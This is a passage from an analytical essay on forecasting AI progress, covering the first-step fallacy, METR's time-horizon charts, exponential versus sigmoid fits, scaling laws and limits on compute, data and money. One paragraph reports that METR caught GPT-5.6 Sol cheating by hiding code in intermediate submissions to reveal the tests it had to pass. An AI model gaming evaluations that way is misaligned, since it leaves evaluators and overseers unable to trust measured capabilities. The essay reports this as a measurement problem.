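Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, revived the idea of the first-step fallacy in 2021. She thinks the fallacy rests on the assumption that narrow intelligence, the ability to do one kind of task, lies on a continuum with general intelligence. If it did, any impressive machine would be a step toward general intelligence for the whole field. She gives three examples of systems that people had described as such steps: IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its question-answering system Watson, and OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the recurring obstacle is common sense.

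Deep Blue supports Mitchell's case. It played chess better than any person alive, but no improvement at chess would have enabled it to hold a conversation. GPT-3 supports her case less well, because ChatGPT grew out of models of the same kind, and its successors can write software, answer medical questions and translate. GPT-3 therefore seems to have been a first step towards a system with many uses. That doesn't prove that the route leads to everything people can do, and Mitchell could fairly reply that many uses are not the same as general intelligence. But because the two systems led to such different results, we have to judge each route separately.

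### Papert's reply, and what happened in chess

Seymour Papert, a mathematician working on AI at MIT, attacked Dreyfus's earlier writing on AI in a draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He complained that whenever one method failed, Dreyfus concluded that the problem had no solution. He also accused Dreyfus of ignoring quantity, since a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might manage a task that was too much for the computers of the 1960s. Papert added that what looked like stagnation to Dreyfus was the field maturing. He compared it to aviation, whose pioneers had built and flown whole aeroplanes, while their successors worked on specialised problems that an outsider might not recognise as progress.

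Much of the quarrel was about chess. Dreyfus had argued that a program must detect when a piece is in danger, and that this depends on the whole position, including who is attacking and what an exchange would lead to. He argued that a simple definition of danger would make the program play crudely, while a full one would be circular because it would rely on other judgements that themselves depended on danger. Human players avoid this, he thought, by seeing the position as a whole.

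Both sides could soon cite a chess game as evidence. Papert told a conference in 1967 that MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. According to Forbes, Bar-Hillel was due to use his chess example the next day, and he told the audience that he seemed to have been wrong. MacHack had beaten Dreyfus, but it did worse against Bar-Hillel, who later went to MIT to play it. It made good, standard moves until the tenth, when he deliberately chose one that no expert would recommend. The program took about a minute and a half to reply, and its move was so bad that he was clearly going to win.

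In 1997 Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by examining enormous numbers of possible moves on very fast hardware. This extended what chess programs had done for decades, so Papert's question about bigger computers was the right one to ask about chess. Dreyfus may have described human players well, but he was wrong to assume that a machine had to play as they do. The New York Review of Books had made a similar objection to his 1972 book, pointing out that an experience may help people solve problems without being necessary for a machine.

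Papert's reply shows that Dreyfus had not proved the goal to be out of reach, but it is weaker as a reason for optimism. Researchers who say they have taken a first step towards the goal still have to give some reason to think so. More computing power was such a reason in chess, but much less of one in translation, where a faster machine with the 1954 rules would have made the same mistakes.

### Reaching the goal by another route

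Machine translation did become useful to many people. In 2021 Mitchell listed translating between hundreds of languages, along with chess, among the things that had turned out relatively easy for machines. Some users, including the US Air Force, had meanwhile kept using programs with hand-written rules. But the big advance of the 2010s came from neural networks, programs that adjust themselves to fit examples. They learned from huge collections of text how to translate, without linguists writing a rule for each decision.

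Someone who left the 1954 demonstration saying that machine translation would only get better was right in the end, though an investor who expected success within five years was wrong. The demonstration gave little reason for either belief, because its method was not the one that eventually worked. At most, it encouraged sponsors to fund research, and the disappointment that followed helped to cut that funding.

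Bar-Hillel also seems to have been partly right. He identified what the rule-writers lacked, and he was right that nobody would supply it by writing down an encyclopedia fact by fact. But he wrongly concluded that no "imaginable program" could work out which pen the story meant. This is the last premise of the argument from failure, that nothing else will remove the fault. It's usually the hardest premise to support because it covers methods nobody has thought of yet. In this case, people had already thought of a rival approach. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe early AI research as a contest between a school that used logic and one that used statistics.

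It is less clear whether Bar-Hillel was wrong about what translation requires. Networks trained on large amounts of text may have learned something that works like knowledge of how big a playpen is, or they may rely only on patterns in the words. Mitchell doubts that such systems understand anything in the human sense. Testing models on Bar-Hillel's own sentence can no longer settle the question, because people have discussed it for over sixty years and the training text probably includes those discussions. He was also writing about translation as good as a qualified human's with nobody checking it, a much higher standard than usefulness.

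### Telling a first step from a dead end

A simple test is to try the system on examples that its makers did not choose. A single question or negative sentence would have been enough to show how narrow the Georgetown program was, and Bar-Hillel exposed MacHack's weakness with one odd move. If a system copes with unfamiliar examples, we have good reason to take it seriously. Failure doesn't prove that the approach can't work, because the system may just be at an early stage. MacHack failed the test, and its successors went on to beat the best human players.

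It also helps to know whether more effort will keep producing similar gains. Ross Quillian had written a program that stored the meanings of 50 or 60 words as a network of links, and Dreyfus asked whether its data grew steadily or exponentially as Quillian added words. If each new word adds the same amount of data, a computer with a thousand times the memory can hold about a thousand times as many words. If each new word doubles the data, the same computer can hold only about ten more. Papert's bigger machines would solve the problem only in the first case. Nobody knew which case applied to Quillian's program. Marvin Minsky, Papert's colleague, conceded that programs of this type "will bog down inexorably as the information files grow".

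For current language models, researchers can measure how performance improves with computing power and data, so this test is easier to apply than it was in the 1960s. It still isn't enough by itself, because an approach can improve steadily until it reaches its limit, as the monkey does when it climbs the tree.

So we also need to ask what is still missing, and whether anyone knows how to supply it. Chess programs needed to examine more positions, and faster computers would let them do that. In translation, Bar-Hillel could name what was missing, but neither he nor his opponents knew how to get it. Victor Yngve, who worked on machine translation at MIT, judged this better than most because he separated the question of whether the goal could be reached from the question of how to reach it. In a letter quoted by the National Academies, he said he was convinced that fully automatic translation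 would one day be feasible. But he wrote that it would take basic knowledge that nobody had, and that it was "anybody's guess how soon this knowledge can be obtained."

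## Extending a trend line

AI forecasters can now plot past progress and extend the line, which Yngve couldn't do. The best-known chart is METR's, which plots the 50% time horizons of leading models against their release dates. Anyone who extends the line assumes the second premise of the argument from progress, that the causes of past improvement will keep operating.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

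METR starts with a set of tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take a person from about a second to 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, times them, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks, it relies largely on experts' estimates. Each AI model then attempts every task several times.

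METR fits a curve to a model's passes and failures to get a single number, the model's 50% horizon. METR (2026) gives the formula in a March note on how its modelling choices affect the results. If a task takes a person time t, the probability that the model completes it is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Here h is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives one half when t equals h, and β controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that best match the model's results.

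A model with an h of 2 hours and a β of 0.6 should complete 78% of 15-minute tasks, 60% of one-hour tasks, 40% of four-hour tasks and 22% of sixteen-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish the same tasks several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks that take people about two hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each task, so someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

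### The chart so far

METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of fourteen models on a larger set of tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 |
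| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

The intervals are wide for the best models because few tasks are long enough to test them. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

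In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, lowering its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The corrected horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes. But this figure depends heavily on a few tasks. Excluding the tasks METR has published lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on five public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

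The formula can also give a model a lower score for performing better, because the data include so few long tasks to constrain the curve. If METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's estimated horizon would fall from 12 hours to 9. Failing a few easy tasks flattens the curve, and a flatter curve stays above 50% for longer.

By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, but warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating (METR, 2026). For example, the model had hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public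 model it had tested with the same scaffold.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. The second half of the title warns that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new task set includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

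### Which part of the line to extend

Each equal step up the vertical axis of METR's chart multiplies the horizon by the same amount, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. To find the doubling time, METR fits a line to the models' release dates and the logarithms of their horizons. The doubling time depends on which models METR includes. The table uses the January doubling times to project Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon one year ahead.

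| Models included | Doubling time | Projected horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| From 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours |
| From 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

All three projections come from the same chart, but the highest is nearly five times the lowest. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 is slightly narrower, with an upper end 4.3 times its lower end. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 a year, while doubling every three and a half months multiplies it by about 10.

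A trend line that starts in 2019 uses more data, but it assumes that the pace of progress still depends on the same factors as it did for GPT-2. A line that starts in 2024 follows recent progress more closely, but a few unusual models can change its slope. METR's first paper suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024, based on only six data points.

The choice of tasks also affects the slope. The doubling time from 2023 was 165 days on METR's old task set and 131 days on the new one, mainly because the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Adding models has mattered less. Poleg, in *Old/New*, reports doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023 from a later METR file with 26 models.

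GPT-6 Astra provides a rough check on the three projections. OpenAI began releasing it in September 2026, a little over nine months after Opus 4.5. By then the slow line had reached 14 hours, the middle one 24 and the fast one 49. The fast line was closest to Astra's figure of a working week, if a working week is 40 hours. But that figure comes from a different set of tasks, and METR's last change of tasks moved some estimates by more than half. Even if the fast line was right for those nine months, that doesn't make the shortest window the best choice in general, because the longest would have done best if progress had slowed in 2026.

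### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

All these projections assume that growth stays exponential. Many sceptics expect a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and later flattens towards a ceiling. They are right that nothing grows exponentially forever, but this doesn't help much with forecasting unless we can tell how far away the ceiling is.

The early part of a sigmoid closely follows an exponential. When the exponential's height is x times the sigmoid's ceiling, the sigmoid's height is x/(1 + x) times the ceiling. The sigmoid is therefore below the exponential by a fraction 1 − 1/(1 + x), which also equals x/(1 + x). So a sigmoid that has reached 1% of its ceiling is 1% below the matching exponential, and one that has reached 10% is 10% below.

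METR's data are too imprecise to show a 10% shortfall from the exponential, since the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 47% below the estimate to 128% above it. The slope wouldn't reveal the difference either. A sigmoid at 10% of its ceiling is also growing only 10% more slowly than the exponential, which would lengthen a doubling time of 131 days to about 145. That is within METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time from 2023.

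If Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon were 10% of a ceiling of about 53 hours, and horizons had been doubling every 89 days, they would reach half the ceiling about nine months later. The sigmoid would then give 27 hours and the matching exponential 53. These differ by only a factor of two, and METR's confidence intervals often extend that far in each direction, so a single new model might not settle which curve was right, although several in a row probably would.

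METR gives two reasons for not fitting a sigmoid. It has seen no sign of the growth slowing, and small differences in early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The second is a good reason to distrust any ceiling estimated from the chart. But it also means the lack of a visible slowdown is weak evidence that the ceiling is far away.

Many other charts have a ceiling because the test has a maximum score. Mollick wrote in 2026 that most graphs of AI ability show the same exponential curve as METR's, and gave four benchmarks as examples. Splained's *Large language models are not improving exponentially* points out that all four scores are capped at 100%. On one of them, GDPval, which compares AI with human professionals, Mollick's curve was at 87% on March 5 and doubled every 237 days, so it would have passed 100% in late April.

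A score that can't exceed 100% has to flatten eventually, even if the models keep improving at the same rate. Splained is therefore right that an exponential can't describe such scores for long, but goes too far in treating their S-shape as evidence that AI itself is slowing down. METR's time horizon has the advantage of having no maximum, but METR has to keep finding longer tasks to measure it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the task set introduced a month earlier as nearly saturated.

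### A sigmoid fitted in February 2026

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) made the most detailed case that METR's data fit a sigmoid. They used the horizons of fifteen leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their best-fitting sigmoid had its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, on June 6, 2025. Horizons were still rising, but on this reading no longer exponentially.

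Their sigmoid fitted the data much better than METR's exponential. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340, so it was typically off by about 5 minutes rather than 18. But they warn that the two are not directly comparable, for reasons that explain much of the gap.

METR fitted its line to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% miss counts the same for a model with a 4-minute horizon as for one with a 160-minute horizon. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to minimise squared errors in the horizon, so the same 20% miss counts 1,600 times as much for the 160-minute model. They then judged both curves by squared errors, the measure their sigmoid was fitted to minimise.

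The sigmoid also has three adjustable numbers, while the exponential has two. A sigmoid with a very distant ceiling is practically an exponential, so the best sigmoid will almost never do worse on the same measure, even when growth really is exponential. A fairer test would compare how well the two curves predict models left out of the fitting. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few models to leave any out.

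They also proposed a two-stage model, in which a system's horizon depends on its base ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning. Developers had long known that language models do better when they write out their working, but they didn't start releasing models trained specifically to do this until OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. In the model, base ability and reasoning follow separate sigmoids. Base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026.

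The model multiplies two parts together, so one can take off as the other levels off, and the total can look exponential until the last part flattens. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of evenly spaced sigmoids. This plausibly explains how several temporary advances could combine into a long exponential. But we can't tell from the data whether a third advance will follow, and a model with only two parts assumes there won't be one. Ge and colleagues accept that their forecast of a plateau depends on there being no new breakthrough, and they leave it to people who know the field to judge how likely one is.

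The scores for the two-stage model are another reason not to read much into small errors. The version with sigmoid parts had an error of 204, and the one with exponential parts had 2,875. METR's simple exponential is a special case of the second version, with the reasoning boost set to zero. A more flexible curve should fit at least as well as its own special case, but this one's error was eight times as large. Ge and colleagues had fitted it to the models' passes and failures on individual tasks, so the comparison depends heavily on how they fitted each curve.

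### What happened to the implied ceiling

A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. On METR's old set of tasks, o3 (released in April 2025) had a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4 (released that July) had a horizon of 109 minutes. The curve's height in June was therefore probably close to 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes.

Opus 4.5 already had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks, well above that. METR published this figure seven weeks before the paper's date, but the data Ge and colleagues used ended just before it. The figure alone was weak evidence against them, because its confidence interval started at 110 minutes.

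On February 20, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Opus 4.6. Its estimate, corrected in March to 11 hours 59 minutes, is 3.6 times the ceiling implied by the curve that best fit the earlier data. Part of the difference comes from the change of tasks, which raised the estimate for o3 by 29% and the one for GPT-5 by 55%. But even if we raise the ceiling by 55%, to 310 minutes, the estimate for Opus 4.6 is more than twice as high. Opus 4.6 also exceeds the ceiling on the private tasks alone.

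This is weaker evidence against the two-stage model, which stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. Horizons that double every 3.6 months don't look like a plateau, but METR's November update came only five months after the predicted inflection point, so it is an early test.

Ge and colleagues had said that they only wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They called continued exponential growth plausible. The failure of their sigmoid doesn't undermine their point about fragility, and in one way supports it, since a curve can fit METR's data very well and still be useless for predicting the next model.

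### Whether a trend lasts as long again

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, lists the paper first among failed forecasts of a plateau. The others were official forecasts that solar power's growth would slow and that falling birth rates would level off, both made repeatedly while the trends continued. Alexander agrees that every exponential eventually bends, but he objects that people expect the bend to come just when they are doing their analysis.

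The list shows that this mistake is common, but it can't show how often such forecasts are wrong, because Alexander chose cases where the forecasts had failed. He also gives the airspeed record as an example of a trend that did flatten. It rose through several generations of engine, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for something faster.

He thinks the best way to forecast a trend is to understand what produces it, as an epidemiologist can work out when an outbreak will run short of people to infect. For someone who knows nothing about the causes, he recommends assuming that the trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates rapid progress in AI from 2019, so under this assumption it would continue for another seven years. He puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

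We can get his figure by assuming that we are equally likely to be looking at a trend at any point in its life. There is then an even chance that it will last at least as long again as it already has. A trend that has lasted a years will end within the next b years only if more than a/(a + b) of its life is already over. The chance of that is 1 − a/(a + b), or b/(a + b). For a trend that has lasted seven years, the chance that it will end within the next two is 2/9, or 22%.

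The answer depends on when the trend began. Someone who thinks current progress comes from reasoning models would date it from September 2024, as Ge and colleagues' account suggests. In May 2026 that trend was about 20 months old, so the same formula gives 2/(1.67 + 2), or about 55%. By late November the trend had continued for another six months, and the figure had fallen to 48%. Changing the start date alone can therefore more than double the estimated chance of an early end.

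Both dates are reasonable because they belong to different trends. Horizons have been growing since 2019, but they have doubled every three or four months only since about 2024. If the faster trend ended, growth might just slow to the older pace.

More fundamentally, the rule gives different answers when applied to time and to resources. Suppose spending on AI doubles every year and the trend will end once a fixed amount of money has been spent. If we don't know that amount, it seems just as natural to assume that the trend will last until developers have spent as much again as they have so far, which would take only about one more year. Someone who believes that money, computing power or data is the limit should therefore expect the trend to end much sooner than Alexander's default suggests. They are also no longer in the state of ignorance for which he recommends that default.

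We are also probably not looking at a random moment in the trend, and the rule doesn't account for this. People argue about how long a trend will last mainly when it has become dramatic, which may happen more often near its end than near its beginning, or the reverse.

A trend can also end by speeding up. In November 2026 METR assessed how much AI was helping with AI research at Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of that help. Progress was measured by scores on well-specified tests, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative,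 and that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. But if the conclusion is right, the old trend at Anthropic has ended in faster progress rather than a plateau.

Alexander's default is most useful for challenging people who are confident that progress is about to stop. They should be able to name a limit and explain why it is close. But the default gives only an even chance that progress will continue for seven years, so anyone confident that it will should also be able to explain why.

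### Whether the scale is even

Extending METR's line also assumes that equal distances on the chart represent equal progress. On the chart's scale, going from 3 minutes to 30 is the same distance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold gains. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) found that the first gain is much easier than the second.

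Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, using a method from educational testing. They estimated how hard each task was from which systems completed it, just as examiners can judge a question's difficulty from which students get it right. They then compared this difficulty with the time the task takes a person. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian allowed that amount to vary, and their version better predicted results on tasks they had not used to fit it.

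Over most of the range, the relationship between task length and difficulty was close to METR's assumption, but between about 2 and 30 minutes it was nearly flat. A 30-minute task in METR's set is typically not much harder for an AI system than a 2-minute one. A slight improvement can therefore raise a system's horizon from a few minutes to half an hour, while the next tenfold increase takes a much larger improvement.

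Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the chart shows exponential growth. They plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it to human time, and after rescaling, their plot almost matched METR's chart. METR's line may therefore be a good record of ability even where the human times marked on the chart are wrong.

This matters for extrapolation because nobody knows how a task's difficulty for AI relates to the time it takes a human beyond 30 hours, METR's old limit. If month-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than week-long ones, a small improvement in the models will make the horizon rise sharply. If they are far more difficult, the line will flatten even though the models are improving as fast as ever. Either bend would look like a change in the pace of AI progress, even though the tasks caused it.

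Outside software, how long a task takes people can be a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by METR that found only a weak connection between the two for tasks about understanding videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks. Anyone forecasting that AI will soon do a month of work therefore needs to specify the kind of work.

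METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of these tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers find it easier to train models on work that a computer can mark, and METR's trend line mostly describes that kind of work.

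### Horizons at work

OpenAI's published figures on how its agents do with its own researchers' tasks are well below what METR's chart might suggest. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the share of tasks agents complete without help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in the latest figures for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. An agent that completes less than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks is a long way from a horizon of a working week.

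In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. He puts agents' 80% horizons at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are more than thirty times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict, so the gap is widening.

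Part of the gap comes from measuring time differently. METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might therefore count as a day or more on METR's scale. Real tasks are also messier than benchmark tasks.

The success rates in the Russian report suggest that the pace of improvement, unlike the level, may not be far from METR's. In METR's formula, each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by the same factor. In the latest OpenAI figures, the odds are 0.85 on the shorter tasks and 0.54 on the longer ones. The odds on the shorter tasks were 0.30 in March, so the rise since then is equivalent to a little more than two doublings of task length, or about one and a half if the gap between shorter and longer tasks is taken from the March figures. If the latest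 figures are for October, that is one doubling every three to five months, close to METR's 3.6.

This is a rough calculation from four percentages, and it conflicts with what Naam found at the higher success rate. Both could be right if agents are quickly getting better at tasks they sometimes complete but only slowly becoming dependable. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents as the models improved. That would hide some of the progress if they now assign harder work, and exaggerate it if they have learned what the agents are good at.

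## What drives improvement and what could slow it

Developers have improved AI models by using more computing power, more data and better methods, and more recently by using AI systems to help with the work. These inputs have grown at different rates and could run short for different reasons.

### What a tenfold increase in computing power buys

At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next word a probability. Its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is the average of this error over a large body of text. It can't fall to zero, because a writer could nearly always have chosen a different word.

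A scaling law describes how the loss falls as training uses more computing power. A common form is

L = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss and C is the training compute, the total number of calculations done in training. L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes, and researchers estimate a and b from models they have already trained. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, still treat a 2022 version by Hoffmann and colleagues, known as Chinchilla, as the basic model. It includes the amount of training text as well as compute.

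As an invented example, suppose L₀ is 1.7, b is 0.15, and the removable part of the loss is now 0.5.

| Training compute | Removable part | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.50 | 2.20 |
| 10 times | 0.35 | 2.05 |
| 100 times | 0.25 | 1.95 |
| 1,000 times | 0.18 | 1.88 |

Each tenfold increase removes about 29% of what was left, so each one brings a smaller improvement than the last. The law predicts these shrinking gains, though people sometimes take them as a sign that scaling has stopped working.

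### Why the loss does not show which faults will go

The loss is an average over all words, and only a few of them matter for any one task. Suppose one word in 1,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 10% to giving it 90%. The loss on those words falls from 2.30 to 0.11, but they are so rare that the overall loss falls by only 0.0022. The first tenfold increase in the table lowers the overall loss by over sixty times as much. A model could therefore learn arithmetic, or fail to, with little visible difference in the loss curve.

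Test scores are closer to what users care about. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method that Ho and colleagues published in 2025. From Epoch's data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points. That is close to the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Each tenfold increase has added roughly the same number of points over many orders of magnitude of compute, although developers have revealed little about how much they have used since 2024. The estimate may also be too high, because newer models tend to have better training methods as well as more compute.

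If the trend line continues, forecasters can predict roughly how much the index will rise, but not whether the next model will still make up phone numbers, as the agent in the CRUX experiment did. Many combinations of gains and losses could produce the same rise in the index. Scaling laws therefore support the second premise of the argument from progress, that the causes of improvement will continue to operate, much better than the third, that those causes will remove a particular fault.

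### Computing power, money and electricity

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The world's stock of AI chips grows more slowly, about 3.3-fold a year. If both rates continued for five years, the largest training runs would need nearly five times their present share of all chips, or would have to last much longer.

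A company can make its next training run bigger by using chips that would otherwise run experiments. By one estimate, only 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final training of its models. But companies find better methods through experiments, so running fewer of them would slow later progress.

Money is a more familiar limit. Nicholas Carlini, who later ran the C compiler project, wrote in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) that the most expensive training run of 2019, for GPT-2, cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, and that the largest runs five years later cost a few tens of millions. If a run cost $30 million in 2024, another thousandfold increase would bring the cost to $30 billion in 2029, and one more would bring it to $30 trillion in 2034, about the size of the entire US economy. Basil Halperin, one of Cunningham's co-authors,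 describes this problem as running out of GDP. Spending growth must therefore slow eventually, though not necessarily next year.

AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still provide most of the money the companies spend. Spending can therefore exceed revenue for a while, but it could fall quickly if investors lost confidence, even if the models were still improving.

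The chips also need buildings and electricity. With the stock of chips growing 3.3-fold each year, electricity use would stay level only if chips also became 3.3 times as efficient each year, far faster than the industry usually manages. Local opposition is also slowing construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that it led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

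### Training data

Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers get the most from a given amount of compute by increasing model size and training text at about the same rate. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore requires about ten times as much text. If compute kept growing at its recent rate, developers would need roughly forty times as much text after five years. One of Drum's commenters thought in 2024 that developers had already used up the internet. A year later, Carlini thought they might run out of text at some point, but not in the next few years.

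Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of training data would matter. Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most improvements in method let a model learn more from the same data, so a shortage need not stop progress. Beren Millidge argues that most of those improvements are improvements in the data, such as removing bad text. Developers can get that kind of gain only once. But companies can also pay experts to write new examples, or have AI systems generate them, and this supply could keep growing. Outsiders know little about how fast it has grown, because AI companies publish almost nothing about their spending on data.

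### Better methods

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Matching GPT-2's loss in 2026 took about 1/700 of the compute it took in 2019, an improvement of about 2.5 times a year. Estimates for models in general range from about 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending on model size and which stages of training the estimates cover. Cunningham and colleagues use three times a year.

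These rates suggest that a four- to fivefold increase in compute adds roughly 9 to 10 points a year on Epoch's index, and a threefold improvement in methods adds roughly 7. If training compute stopped growing, progress would slow by more than half but not stop.

If developers couldn't build bigger models, they might also get less from their researchers' ideas, which would slow progress further. Gundlach and colleagues found that methods have improved faster for the largest models than for small ones, which suggests that some new methods help only when developers use more compute.

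Improvements also take a lot of work. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster. METR interviewed two of the main contributors, asked an AI model for an estimate, and put the work behind each 1% gain at about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, the 33-fold gain would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. METR considers its estimate very uncertain.

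### Practice on tasks a computer can check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behavior in its successful attempts more likely. Carlini describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method in early 2025 to make its reasoning model r1, by giving an earlier model hard problems and rewarding correct answers.

The method works best when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and when the model already succeeds occasionally, because the training needs successful attempts to reinforce. Even a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has about a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. This is one reason a demonstration that took many attempts can be a sign of what a later model will do reliably, at least for tasks with checkable answers.

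Nobody outside the AI companies can say how far reinforcement learning will improve models, because most of its scaling laws are unpublished. Carlini suggested that it might be a one-off trick, and that each further trick might be harder to find. Developers also have to build the tasks that models practice on. Cunningham and colleagues think this work is at an early stage and that AI systems could help with it.

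### More computing for each answer

A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it write out more reasoning or make several attempts. Estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues imply that running a model with ten times the compute adds 8 to 15 points to its score on Epoch's index. This is about as much as the gain from ten times the training compute, or somewhat less, but the developer pays for training once and for the extra compute every time the model answers. The estimates rest on research from 2023, before reasoning models existed.

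Companies have increased this kind of spending very quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, and it can't keep growing at that rate for long because it can't exceed 100%.

### AI that helps to build AI

AI systems could offset some of these limits if they speed up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing all their own code to copying snippets from chatbots, then to using agents that edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic says that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the Claude Code preview, and that code output per person has risen eightfold.

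A chart published by OpenAI and reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

These figures are good evidence that researchers use AI heavily, but lines of code and dollars spent don't measure research. Staff can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR, which was then assessing the company, considered those answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

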